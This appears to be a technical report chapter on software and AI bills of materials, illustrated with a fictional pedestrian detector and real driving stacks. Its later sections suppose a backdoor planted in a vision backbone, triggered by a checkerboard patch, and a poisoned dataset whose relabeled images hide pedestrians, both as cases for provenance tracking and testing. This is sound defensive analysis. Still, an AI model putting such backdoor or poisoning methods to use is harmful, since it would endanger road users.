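An SBOM's contents also depend on when it is made. *Types of Software Bill of Material (SBOM) Documents*, a guide that volunteers drafted and CISA published in April 2023, describes six types: design, source, build, analyzed, deployed and runtime. SPDX's *SbomType* uses the same six values for generation context. The 2026 guidance accepts simpler labels, such as "before build", "build" and "after build".

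For lightwatch, a tool that reads the source files and the manifest, one that runs during the build and one that analyses the finished program would plausibly give these results:

| Component | From source | During the build | From the finished binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| framekit | 4.7 or later | 4.8.0 | 4.8.0 |
| pixjpeg | Missing | 2.0.3 | 2.0, exact release unclear |
| runnet | 6, any release | 6.2 | 6, exact release unclear |
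| signalnet | Missing | 7 | An unidentified data file |
| checkit | Listed | Absent | Absent |

The source SBOM is easy to make because it needs no access to the build. In this example, it lists a testing library that is not installed in the car and omits two components that are, pixjpeg and signalnet. A lock file would give the tool exact versions of framekit and runnet but would not reveal the two missing components.

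The build SBOM is the best of the three for lightwatch because the tool runs while the program is being built, but a build tool would not necessarily recognise a decoder inside another project's source code. In this example, framekit's developers publish their own SBOM that lists pixjpeg, and Northlane's tool copies the entry. Some real libraries can already generate their own SBOMs. From version 5.9.4, the encryption library wolfSSL does this when the developer runs `make sbom` after a normal build (Ishikiriyama, 2026, *wolfSSL 5.9.4 Introduces Automated SBOM Generation for CRA Compliance*).

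A carmaker can analyze the finished binary without Northlane's help, so it can use this method on old firmware or to check a supplier's list. The analysis tool looks for traces in the compiled code, such as version numbers and error messages. It finds pixjpeg, which the source scan missed, but it cannot tell releases 2.0.3 and 2.0.4 apart if their error messages are identical.

All three SBOMs can differ from what is installed on the car. Northlane built lightwatch with runnet 6.2, but the carmaker may have installed 6.0 on the vehicle. Autoware has a similar mismatch between its desktop and Jetson versions of TensorRT. Only an SBOM of the deployed or running system would show runnet 6.0, but a runtime SBOM may miss a component that the system uses only in rare conditions, such as a routine for failed cameras, until those conditions occur.

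### From advisory to affected car

Suppose that pixjpeg's developers publish an advisory on a Monday morning. All versions before 2.0.4 can write outside their allotted memory when they decode a specially prepared picture, and the flaw has a CVE number, its entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A carmaker with Northlane's build SBOM on file can respond as follows:

1. Its software reads the identifier `pkg:generic/pixjpeg` and the range "before 2.0.4" from the advisory.
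2. It searches the stored SBOMs and finds pixjpeg 2.0.3 in lightwatch 2.1.0.
3. It follows the dependencies upwards, from pixjpeg to framekit to lightwatch, and then to the releases of the driving stack that include lightwatch.
4. It compares those releases with the carmaker's own record of what each car runs, which gives a list of cars.
5. An engineer asks Northlane whether lightwatch can actually execute the flawed code.

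A computer can do the first four steps in minutes. The fifth needs a person because a matching version number does not prove that the car is at risk. If the cameras send raw images, lightwatch may never decode a JPEG. The engineer can also use the dependency graph to work out what to ask for. Pixjpeg is inside framekit and framekit is inside lightwatch, so the carmaker cannot install a new pixjpeg separately. Northlane has to patch the copy or wait for framekit's developers to do so, then rebuild and test lightwatch.

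Without an SBOM, the carmaker's engineers search their own code for pixjpeg and find nothing. They then write to every supplier whose software handles images. Someone at Northlane checks lightwatch's manifest, sees no mention of pixjpeg, and replies that the company does not use it. The carmaker closes the case while the flawed decoder is still in its cars. CISA expects SBOMs to make responses much faster, though it gives no measurements, but in this example the bigger benefit of an SBOM is a correct answer.

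A poor SBOM could lead to the same mistake. The source SBOM for lightwatch has no entry for pixjpeg, so the carmaker's software would report no match, and people would trust the result because a computer had checked. The SBOM from the finished binary would produce a possible match, since "2.0" could mean the flawed release or the repaired one, and an engineer would have to ask Northlane. The carmaker can use the generation context to judge a result in advance, because no match in a source SBOM is weaker evidence that the flaw is absent than no match in a build SBOM.

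Suppose the next advisory concerns a widely used compression library. Lightwatch's build SBOM does not list the library, but it marks runnet's dependencies as "unknown", and an inference runtime could well use compression to store its files. The carmaker therefore cannot rule out the flaw and has to ask Corvid.

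## What an SBOM misses and what its vulnerability matches mean

In the pixjpeg example, the carmaker went from an advisory to a list of affected cars in minutes. An SBOM works this well only if it is complete, its component names match those in the vulnerability databases, a match means that the product is exposed, and somebody acts on the result. Each of these conditions often fails in real software, including driving software.

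### Three driving stacks, two scans

Haque and colleagues scanned the third-party code in Apollo, openpilot and Autoware Core in two ways. They used Semgrep, a commercial tool that checks a project's dependencies for known flaws and tries to detect whether the project uses the flawed part. They also generated an SBOM for each repository with Microsoft's SBOM tool and compared it with vulnerability databases using Grype, a free scanner.

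| | Apollo | openpilot | Autoware Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies that Semgrep scanned | 1,515 | 314 | 0 |
| Semgrep findings | 91 | 1 | 0 |
| Components in Microsoft's SBOM | 1,532 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Grype findings | 84 | 3 | 0 |

The two scans gave roughly similar results for Apollo. Semgrep rated 15 of its findings critical and 37 high, while Grype rated 10 critical and 35 high. The totals overstate the number of separate problems, because the scans count a package once for each version in the repository. Haque and colleagues list seven of Apollo's worst Grype findings, which cover only three packages: ejs appears once, and json5 and loader-utils appear three times each.

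They conclude from the Semgrep results that Apollo has the largest security exposure of the three, but the numbers don't support that ranking. Apollo has the most findings, but it also has by far the most dependencies that the scanners could read. Most of a project's risk could be in the part the scanners couldn't read.

### A clean result over an empty list

Haque and colleagues suggest that Autoware Core's clean Semgrep result may reflect a smaller or more contained codebase. But Semgrep checked no dependencies, so it would have given the same result for a repository full of flawed libraries. Another tool in the same study analysed 605 C and C++ files in the repository. Autoware also needs ROS 2 and Ubuntu to run, and these bring in many packages.

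An engineer can test whether a clean scan means anything by adding a component with a known flaw and scanning again. If the scanner misses the flaw, the clean result was not evidence that the project had no known flaws.

The most likely reason for the zero is the way C++ projects get their libraries. Cheng and colleagues report that C++ makes up 92.1% of the code in Autoware's main repository and 74.5% in Apollo. Python and JavaScript developers mostly take packages from one registry, and their package managers can write a lock file that a scanner reads easily. C++ has no standard registry or package manager. A library can come from Ubuntu's package collection, a link to another repository, a manual download, or source code copied into the project. Some of these routes leave no record of the library's version.

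Each ROS package lists its dependencies in a file called `package.xml`, usually without versions. A developer who needs the mathematics library Eigen writes `<depend>eigen</depend>`. During installation, a tool called rosdep translates that name into the Ubuntu package `libeigen3-dev`, and Ubuntu's package manager fetches whatever version its server offers that day. A scanner that looks only for lock files misses these dependencies, and one that reads `package.xml` finds their names but cannot tell whether the installed versions fall within the range in an advisory.

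Openpilot has had the same gap. Ecosyste.ms' *Edison-CBS / openpilot*, an automatic listing for an older copy of the project, gives 471 dependencies. It has an asterisk instead of a version for both FFmpeg, which handles video, and ZeroMQ, which passes messages between programs, so it lacks the versions needed to check some of the libraries that matter most. The total is also higher than the number of dependencies that run in the car, because it includes code-style checkers and steps in GitHub's build service.

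Scanning the installed system gives a better list than scanning the source. Inside an Autoware container, Ubuntu keeps a database of every package it has installed, with exact versions. This scan would still miss copied source code and the separately attached models and maps.

Even a perfect SBOM won't reveal flaws in the code that a project's own developers wrote. The integer error in Autoware's rectangle trimming was in first-party code, so no search for flawed dependencies would have found it. A separate Semgrep scan of the source code produced 71 findings in Apollo, 57 in openpilot and 7 in Autoware Core. Nearly all of the openpilot findings were outside the third-party components.

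### How far the tools disagree

Scanner results also differ for software that is much easier to scan than C++. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a comparison in which nine tools reported from 17 to 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same Java and JavaScript application.

Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tried to find out why. They took 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects from GitHub, made a fresh lock file for each, and treated it as the correct list of packages. Then they measured how many of those packages appeared in the SBOMs from three popular tools.

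| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |
| cdxgen | 98.72–99.91% | 99.34–100% |

JavaScript lock files include packages that developers use only for testing and building, and a tool that leaves those out on purpose gets a low score. The low figures for Syft and Trivy therefore do not mean that the tools missed more than half of each product. Prado and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to such differences in assumptions rather than to bugs. But if two suppliers send a carmaker SBOMs with 400 and 900 entries, the carmaker still cannot tell whether the first product is smaller or the first supplier's tool leaves out more kinds of package.

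The researchers also deleted the lock files and ran the tools on the manifests alone. Syft and Trivy then produced empty SBOMs. Cdxgen did better with JavaScript because it installed the dependencies itself and recorded what it had installed. However, the versions it fetches when it runs may differ from those in the product, and installing packages to list them can fetch a malicious release.

Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, are more optimistic. They studied 2,414 repositories in four languages and found that SBOM tools give accurate and consistent results when they read a lock file that covers transitive dependencies. They attribute the bad SBOMs in earlier studies to the use of manifests as input. The Rust results of Prado and colleagues mostly agree with this, but their JavaScript results show that a lock file doesn't determine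 which packages a tool will list. Neither study tested C++, so they provide little evidence that SBOMs would be accurate for Autoware or the C++ part of Apollo.

The tools are less accurate for fields other than names and versions. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports that every tool it tested was under 20% accurate for suppliers and licences. The 2026 minimum elements require a producer and a licence for every component, so a supplier who relies on the tools alone will deliver many wrong entries.

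### One flaw, several names

A correct SBOM entry doesn't help find a flaw if the vulnerability database lists that flaw under another name. One example is yajl-ruby, a package that Grype flagged in openpilot. It lets Ruby programs use a C library called YAJL to read JSON, a common data format.

Two of the public records for flaws in this code describe them as flaws in the Ruby package yajl-ruby. Debian, the Linux distribution, also tracks both against jsonlite, a package for the statistics language R, and lists versions 1.7.2 and 1.8.4 as vulnerable. An Ubuntu notice from July 2023, listed in the public vulnerability database GCVE, covers both under a third name, yajl. An SBOM that lists jsonlite 1.8.4 is accurate, but a scanner whose data links the flaws only to yajl-ruby will not flag it.

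Comma.ai has changed how it handles such libraries, which helps with half of this problem. Ecosyste.ms describes a repository, created in August 2025, where the company keeps its own copies of third-party code and wraps each one as a Python package. PyPI now lists packages such as `comma-deps-ffmpeg`, `comma-deps-eigen` and `comma-deps-zeromq`. A Python lock file can record these with exact versions instead of an asterisk. But advisories refer to FFmpeg, not `comma-deps-ffmpeg`, so a search by name will find nothing unless someone records which FFmpeg release is inside the package.

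The FFmpeg package is also a "minimal build for openpilot" that leaves out parts of the original. If a flaw is later found in one of those parts, a match by version would be a false alarm.

### Where the flagged packages run

All the flagged packages that Haque and colleagues name in Apollo come from npm, the JavaScript registry. Apollo does not use JavaScript to steer the car, so interpreting these matches requires knowing what the packages do there.

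Two of them, tar-fs and postcss, appear in GitHub's *chore(deps): bump the npm_and_yarn group across 5 directories with 16 updates* (2026), an automatic proposal to update a copy of Apollo. It lists both as indirect dependencies in the folder `modules/dreamview/frontend`. Dreamview is a web page for the people operating the car. According to Apollo's *Dreamview Usage Table*, it shows the planned path and the state of the hardware, and lets operators turn driving modules on and off and start autonomous driving.

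So the packages belong to an important interface, but most of them probably never reach the finished page. *Dreamview frontend*, the instructions for a version of the page that another project publishes separately, has developers install the npm packages and then build them into a bundle. Many packages are used only during that build and left out of the bundle. Postcss processes style sheets, loader-utils serves the program that makes the bundle, and tar-fs unpacks archives. The tar-fs flaw lets a specially made archive write files outside its own folder, which would endanger the computer that builds the page. The flaw does not directly endanger a car on the road, but a compromised build computer could, as the LiteLLM attacks showed.

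A library that ends up in the bundle deserves more attention because it runs in the same page as the start command. The labels in the SBOM or the update tool won't reliably identify such libraries. For example, GitHub's proposal marks webpack-dev-server, a server that developers use while writing a page, as a production dependency in one folder and a development dependency in two others.

Openpilot's three findings concern yajl-ruby 1.2.1 and rake 10.3.2, a Ruby build tool. Haque and colleagues don't say which file in the repository lists them. Openpilot is written mainly in C++ and Python, so the two packages are more likely to be leftovers from documentation or tests than software on the device in the car. That guess isn't enough to dismiss the findings, but an engineer would need only a few minutes to find the file and check whether anything uses it.

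None of the named packages in either project therefore has a known role in perceiving the road, planning a path or controlling the car. Some of the 91 findings in Apollo may be in packages that do, as Haque and colleagues name only a few. They say Semgrep classed the findings as reachable, unreachable or needing review, but they don't say how many are in each group, which would have been more informative than the total.

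### Reachability and VEX

A flaw is reachable if the product can actually execute the flawed code. Lightwatch contains the flawed decoder pixjpeg as part of framekit. Suppose Northlane's engineers trace which functions call which:

```
lightwatch          → framekit.crop
lightwatch          → framekit.resize
framekit.open_file  → pixjpeg.decode    (flawed)
```

Lightwatch crops and resizes raw camera images. Only `open_file` uses the flawed decoder, and nothing in lightwatch calls `open_file`. The version match was correct, but cars with lightwatch 2.1.0 are not at risk from this flaw.

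Northlane can tell its customers so in a VEX statement. VEX stands for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, and it is a machine-readable format for a supplier's verdict on one flaw in one product. A product can be affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. Slightly simplified, Northlane's statement would be:

```
vulnerability:  (the CVE number of the pixjpeg flaw)
product:        pkg:generic/lightwatch@2.1.0
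status:         not_affected
justification:  vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path
```

The carmaker's software reads this and removes the alert, with no need for an engineer to write to Northlane.

The statement is only as reliable as the analysis behind it. Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX communicates a verdict without providing a way to reach one, and that it moves the work from the customer to the supplier. Northlane also has a reason to prefer "not affected", since it would otherwise have to rebuild, retest and ship a new version.

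The analysis can also be wrong. A C++ program can choose which function to call while it runs, for example by picking an image decoder based on the first few bytes of a file. A tool that traces calls in the source code may miss that path and wrongly clear the product. A more conservative tool treats every decoder as reachable, which brings back the false alarm. For a driving system, wrongly clearing the product is much worse than a false alarm.

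A change to the product can also invalidate the verdict. If lightwatch 2.2.0 adds a service function that opens saved pictures, that function will call `open_file` and make the flaw reachable, even though pixjpeg has not changed. The statement therefore names version 2.1.0, and the carmaker must not apply it to later releases.

Zhou and colleagues made accurate SBOMs from lock files, ran vulnerability scanners on them, and checked a set of the alerts by hand. They judged 92.0% of those alerts false, mostly because the program never called the flawed code. Automatic analysis of function calls removed 61.9% of the false alerts.

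That is a big improvement, but about four out of five remaining alerts would still be false, even if the analysis kept every real one. Out of 1,000 alerts, 920 would be false and 80 real, and the analysis would remove about 570 of the false ones and leave 350. The public databases also often don't record which function contains the flaw, so a tool may lack the information it needs for the analysis.

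### Who acts on the alerts

The workload is growing. Vulnerability databases recorded more than 100,000 new flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck, a security company, attributes most of the increase to AI and says that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

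About 98.6% of recorded flaws are not known to have been used in an attack, so a team that treats every match as urgent will waste most of its time. But 1.4% of 100,000 is still 1,400 exploited flaws, and if that share held steady while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too.

It's unclear how many organisations do anything with the SBOMs they get. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 studies published up to September 2024. In one survey, 31 of 138 practitioners actively used SBOMs, 20 of them weekly. Practice has probably changed since then, because more buyers ask for SBOMs and more laws require them, but a requirement to supply an SBOM doesn't oblige anyone to read it.

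Apollo's history shows people responding to warnings, with mixed results. In *dreamview*, Liu replaced a plugin in the operators' web page to avoid vulnerable dependencies. Apollo's *yarn.lock* (2021) records that in March 2021 another developer undid an update of the 3D graphics library three from version 0.84.0 to 0.125.0, without a recorded reason. An update that large can easily break a display, but delaying an update has drawbacks too.

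Copies of a project can also keep flawed packages after a fix is available. The copy of Apollo in GitHub's proposal still had tar-fs 2.1.1 in March 2026, although version 2.1.2 fixed the archive flaw. A company that builds a vehicle on a copy of an open driving stack inherits its old packages and gets the original project's fixes only if somebody applies them.

Motional, a company that develops driverless cars, built *CVE Tracker*, which keeps a database of the vulnerabilities it has already reported and shows only new ones. This makes daily scans more manageable because engineers don't see the same alerts repeatedly. But an engineer may dismiss a flaw as unreachable and never see it again, even if a later code change makes it reachable. A team that uses such a filter should recheck dismissed flaws with each release.

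### Are SBOMs mainly a source of noise?

The case for saying so is fairly strong. If more than nine in ten alerts are false, engineers learn to ignore them, and Zhou and colleagues warn that they may then overlook a real one. Better SBOMs don't solve this, because the 92.0% false-alert rate was measured with accurate ones. False alerts create more work than usual in a driving project, since every unnecessary update means testing safety-relevant software again.

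The false alarms come from the scanner's crude comparison of versions rather than from the SBOM, and a scanner that examined the installed software directly would produce the same ones. But this is a weak defence of the SBOM if the supplier delivers it specifically so that the customer can scan it.

An SBOM also helps a company find where it uses a particular component, a benefit the 92.0% does not measure. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the Java logging library Log4j. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that the flaw was hidden in more than 10 million software projects. Each company needed to know where it had Log4j, and with a complete inventory, it could find out in one search.

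A version match is far more likely to mean real exposure when the release is malicious than when it merely contains a vulnerability. LiteLLM 1.82.8 endangered every machine that installed it, so tracing function calls would have been pointless. Once the news was out, an organization could have found those machines quickly with an inventory that covered developers' computers and build servers.

The noise in vulnerability matches is a good reason not to judge a product by its number of matches or make engineers clear every alert, but a poor reason to do without the inventory. For safety, missed vulnerabilities are also worse than false alarms. Sorting Apollo's 91 findings will take somebody a few days, and most will probably turn out to be harmless, but with zero findings for Autoware Core, nobody has a reason to investigate.

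## Bills of materials for AI models and training data

Suppose Northlane, the fictional supplier of lightwatch, wants a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Its engineers train the network twice with the same code, once with night-time photographs among the training images and once without. The two resulting files are the same size and would have identical lists of code packages, but the network trained without night-time photographs misses many people in the dark whom the other finds.

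Models that share the same code can differ in their weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts until the network's answers match the examples. Researchers who trace how models descend from one another therefore look at weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if its makers took another model's weights and then trained, merged or quantised them (stored the numbers at lower precision). Using the same architecture or code does not count.

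An ordinary SBOM can include an entry for a model, as lightwatch's did for signalnet, but the model's name, version and hash don't identify what the training images showed. An SBOM for AI, also called an AIBOM, adds records of how the makers produced the model and what data they used.

### The G7 minimum elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* in May 2026, in collaboration with the European Commission. Its 50 elements supplement the general minimum elements for SBOMs and fall into seven clusters.

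| Cluster | Elements | What the most telling ones record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the SBOM, with which tool and at what stage |
| System-level properties | 9 | How data moves between components, how the system uses that data, and the intended application |
| Models | 13 | The hash of the weights, known limitations, lineage and training method |
| Datasets | 10 | Where the data came from, how sensitive it is, and its hash |
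| Infrastructure | 2 | The runtime and libraries, and a link to a hardware inventory |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, and a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Robustness against manipulation, and operating figures such as uptime and delay |

The agencies also considered an element for a system's level of autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may handle autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. A carmaker would want that entry near the top, since it distinguishes a system that a driver supervises from one that drives alone.

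The agencies write that the listed elements "are not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that a voluntary list cannot serve as a baseline. They also consider some elements, such as security controls, too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently.

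Their shorter list has separate entries for a model's lineage and a dataset's version. The G7 list includes lineage as one part of the model's description and has no element specifically for a dataset's version. Both gaps cause problems in the next example.

### A record for a pedestrian detector

Northlane calls its detector walkernet. The engineers start from a backbone, a network that somebody else has already trained on a large, general collection of images so that it can pick out edges, textures and shapes. They choose streetbase 1.2, which an invented university laboratory offers for download, and continue its training on pictures of pedestrians. This second stage is called fine-tuning. Northlane fills in the model elements like this:

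| Model element | Entry for walkernet |
|---|---|
| Name, version, identifier | walkernet, 3, `pkg:generic/walkernet@3` |
| Producer, timestamp | Northlane, 2 November 2026 |
| Description | Finds pedestrians up to 60 metres away; untested in snow; fine-tuned from streetbase 1.2 |
| Hash value, hash algorithm | 5be0…, SHA-256 |
| Properties | Convolutional network with 25 million parameters |
| Input-output properties | Takes a colour image; returns boxes, each with a score from 0 to 1 |
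| Training properties | Supervised fine-tuning; the backbone's first layers kept fixed |
| Licence | Proprietary |
| External references | Address of the test report |

The training images come from three places: a public collection, a company called Roadframe, and Northlane's own simulator.

| Dataset element | citywalk | nightwalk | kerbside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Public; for fine-tuning and testing | Private; for fine-tuning | Private; for fine-tuning |
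| Content | 60,000 street photographs | 25,000 street photographs | 15,000 computer-generated scenes |
| Identifier | Public download address | Roadframe's catalogue number | Northlane's storage address |
| Hash | b83a… | 0f6d… | 92ce… |
| Provenance | Volunteers' dashboard cameras | Withheld by Roadframe | Northlane's simulator |
| Statistical properties | 4% at night | All at night | All in daylight; half show a child |
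| Sensitivity | Faces and number plates | Faces | No personal data |
| Dependency relationship | A labelling tool | Unknown | Simulator 5.1 |
| Licence | Open | Commercial contract | Proprietary |

These 100,000 images were used only in the second stage of walkernet's training. In the first stage, the laboratory trained streetbase on millions of pictures from the web, and it never published a list of them. Northlane should add a fourth dataset to the bill of materials, with most of its fields marked "unknown", so that readers don't assume the three listed datasets are the only ones.

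### How CycloneDX and SPDX carry the record

In CycloneDX, a model is a component of the type `machine-learning-model`, with its parent models listed as ancestors. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, recommends recording every change to a model in this family history, including fine-tuning, quantisation and conversion to another file format. In shortened form, walkernet's entry is:

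```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "walkernet",
  "version": "3",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5be0…" }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "streetbase",
      "version": "1.2"
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "object-detection",
      "datasets": [
        { "ref": "citywalk-2.1" },
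        { "ref": "nightwalk-1" },
        { "ref": "kerbside-1" }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Each `ref` points to a separate record in the file, where the dataset can have a version, hash and ancestors. A maker can also describe a dataset inside the model's entry, which is simpler for private data, but the guide recommends separate records for most security work. An ancestor's version is easy to forget, and the guide's example of a fine-tuned Llama model leaves it out, so a reader can't tell which release the model was tuned from.

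SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, added optional groups of fields for models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2025) recounts how volunteers considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36. To encourage adoption, they made only five compulsory for a model and six for a dataset. One optional field, `sensor`, records what collected the data, so a buyer can compare it with the sensor on its own vehicle. SPDX can also record relationships between models and datasets, as in "walkernet `trainedOn` citywalk" and "walkernet `descendantOf` streetbase".

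### A flaw in the backbone

Suppose researchers discover a backdoor planted in streetbase 1.2 that can make networks built on it overlook anyone wearing a certain checkerboard patch. A carmaker that uses walkernet searches its records for streetbase's hash and finds nothing, because fine-tuning changed the weights and the file in the car therefore has a different hash.

A search by name works if Northlane listed streetbase as an ancestor. If the lineage is only in the description, the software has to find the name in free text, and an engineer may have written "the university backbone" instead.

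The search also has to go back more than one generation. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) reconstructs family trees of language models, in which each tree starts from one pretrained model and every later model has exactly one parent. It assumes that no model in the tree is missing. A carmaker can't assume this, because streetbase may have inherited the backdoor from an older network that the laboratory never mentioned, and the search would then stop before reaching that network. A merged model, made by combining the weights of several others, has more than one parent to check.

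Finding streetbase among walkernet's ancestors doesn't prove that walkernet has the flaw. Engineers can trace function calls in ordinary code, but a set of weights has none to trace. To find out, Northlane has to add the patch to pedestrians in its test images and count how many the detector misses. The training entry gives a reason to expect the flaw, because Northlane kept the backbone's first layers fixed and whatever those layers learned is still there.

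### A withdrawn or poisoned dataset

Suppose that Roadframe withdraws nightwalk because the people in the photographs never agreed to appear in it. The record shows at once that walkernet used it. But Northlane can't delete the photographs from a trained network as it would delete a library, because they have influenced weights throughout it. The dependable remedy is to train a new version without them.

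The dataset entries list 2,400 night-time photographs in Citywalk and 25,000 in nightwalk, so Northlane would lose more than 90% of its night images by removing nightwalk. A new version trained on the remaining images would comply with the withdrawal but would probably be worse at finding people in the dark, so Northlane needs replacement photographs before it retrains.

Poisoning is harder to trace. Suppose a volunteer relabeled 300 photographs of people with yellow umbrellas as empty street in citywalk 2.1, while version 2.0 is clean. Both versions have the same name and download address. The hash can identify the version Northlane used if Northlane computed it from the original download. If the engineers resized the photographs before hashing them, the hash will match neither version. A version number or download date would have identified the version, which is why Friedman and Leiserson's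 separate entry is useful.

Northlane also tested walkernet on part of citywalk, so the test results are suspect too. One of the poisoned pictures showed a man with a yellow umbrella but was labeled as an empty street, so when the detector missed him, the test counted the miss as a correct answer.

### The same weights in a different runtime

Walkernet has the same mismatch as lightwatch. Northlane tested it on a desktop computer with runnet 6.2, but the carmaker's vehicles have runnet 6.0. The weights file and its hash are the same on both machines.

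The same detector may behave differently in the car than on the desktop. Some runtimes quantise weights as they load them, for example from 32 bits per number to 8, which makes the network faster but introduces small rounding errors. A pedestrian at dusk might score 0.52 on the desktop but 0.49 in the car, and a car that reacts only to scores above 0.50 would not brake.

The G7 list covers the runtime under infrastructure software but has no element that links it to the test results. The carmaker's record can therefore correctly list runnet 6.0 without showing that Northlane got its results on 6.2. SPDX 3.0 has a similar gap because its designers found deployment and configuration details hard to capture and postponed them to version 3.1.

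Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, extend CycloneDX with an `inferenceContext` field. It records the device, the quantisation and the batch size, which is the number of inputs the network processes at once. Their software also captures the model's state before loading, during the run and afterwards. They tried it on a program for predicting cancer outcomes in a simulated research environment, so how well it would work on a vehicle's computer is unknown.

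If the carmaker instead converts the weights to 8 bits before installing them, it creates a new file with a new hash. Following the CycloneDX guide, the carmaker should record and test this file as a separate model, with walkernet 3 listed as its ancestor.

### How complete the records are

Most public models come with much less information than walkernet. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a free OWASP generator that reads a model's public information and writes a CycloneDX record. They ran it on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each and checked which fields it filled.

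| Information in the record | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| A description with real content | 0.22% |

The generator also scores each record for completeness. The average was 54.31 out of 100, and none scored above 68.7. These scores overstate how complete the records are, because 20 points are for basic fields that every record had, such as the format's name and version.

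The generator probably caused some of the gaps. None of the 97,940 records included the model's intended use, although many publishers describe it in the model card, the page of documentation that accompanies a model. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's methods may affect which fields appear. The figures are therefore better evidence of what a buyer gets from an automatic tool than of what publishers disclose.

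Text-generation models make up 84% of the sample, so the averages are a poor guide to vision models. Of the 1,082 image-classification models, the group closest to a backbone like streetbase, 84% named a dataset but only 4% had a safety-risk assessment. An engineer choosing a backbone can therefore often find out which dataset it was trained on, but will rarely find an assessment of its risks.

Companies that fill in such records for third-party models also have to do some of the work by hand. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that, at a large multinational software company, automatic collection from sources such as Hugging Face could fill 40% of the fields for these models.

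Evidence about model lineage is mixed. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) covers 2,055 cases, nearly all fine-tuned models, with known base models. A simple program collected the model names in each model card's text, and the correct base model was among them 54.3% of the time. The program did not use the card's structured header, which can also name the base model, so the full cards may include the correct name more often. But the test could not include models whose parentage nobody has documented.

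Outsiders can sometimes check a model's stated lineage from its behaviour. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared statistical traces in the output of 18 image generators with their documented family tree. The two rankings of closeness had a correlation of 0.46, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A method that accurate could raise doubts about a false claim but couldn't settle them, and it may not work as well on a pedestrian detector.

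### Who can check the claims

The most serious objection to these records is that they consist largely of the supplier's own statements. A program can check that a file follows the format, but a file that passes can still contain false or even impossible values. An example in the CycloneDX guide would pass, though it gives a language model's accuracy as 58.2 with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72, which should include 58.2 but doesn't. Someone apparently applied the margin of 0.72 to the confidence level, 95%, instead of the score.

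Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, propose a chain of signed records as a remedy. For walkernet it would work as follows:

1. Northlane hashes each training dataset and signs a record of the hash, source and licence.
2. It signs a record of the training code, including that code's SBOM.
3. After training, it signs a record that ties the datasets and the code to the hash of the finished weights.
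4. A final record ties the weights and their settings to the code that runs them in the car.

The carmaker can recompute the hashes to detect whether anyone replaced the weights after training. The chain also covers the development toolchain, so if a flaw turns up in a library that Northlane used only for training, the carmaker can use the records to find the models that the library helped produce.

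Safronov and colleagues claim that their approach has advantages over SPDX and CycloneDX, but part of their comparison is out of date. They say SPDX treats datasets like ordinary files, although version 3.0 already had dedicated dataset fields. They make a stronger case for signed links between data, code and weights.

As with an ordinary SBOM, the signatures don't show that the list is complete, so Northlane could leave out an embarrassing dataset. If the volunteer poisoned citywalk before Northlane hashed it, the poisoned copy will pass as genuine. Safronov and colleagues concede that "trusted" doesn't mean secure. They also have no procedure yet for withdrawing trust from everything that depended on a component later found to be bad, which Northlane would need after the citywalk discovery.

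Erfan and colleagues describe two other proposals that make a false record harder to write. AIBoMGen creates the signed record during training, and AICert uses hardware to bind the training settings and dataset hashes to the resulting model. Both would make it harder for Northlane to leave out a dataset it had used, but neither would reveal that the dataset's labels were wrong.

Dataset size is a weak reason not to hash fine-tuning data like Northlane's. At 2 megabytes each, 100,000 images come to 200 gigabytes, which a computer that hashes 500 megabytes a second can process in less than seven minutes.

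For pre-training data, which can run to petabytes, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing hashes of a sample. Sampling is poor protection against a small, deliberate change. If the sample covers 1% of the blocks and an attacker alters 50 blocks, there is about a 60% chance that the sample includes none of them.

### Secrets and behaviour

Suppliers may also refuse to disclose information. Friedman and Leiserson expect data origin and lineage to be missing most often for the most widely used commercial models, because their makers treat this information as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields and have suppliers mark each gap, as in an ordinary SBOM. A buyer could then ask for an assurance about one point, or for an outside assessment, without seeing the data.

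This compromise is reasonable for privacy or licensing questions, which an assessor can answer once. It works less well for poisoning, because the carmaker again depends on the supplier, Roadframe, to check warnings against the sources it has withheld.

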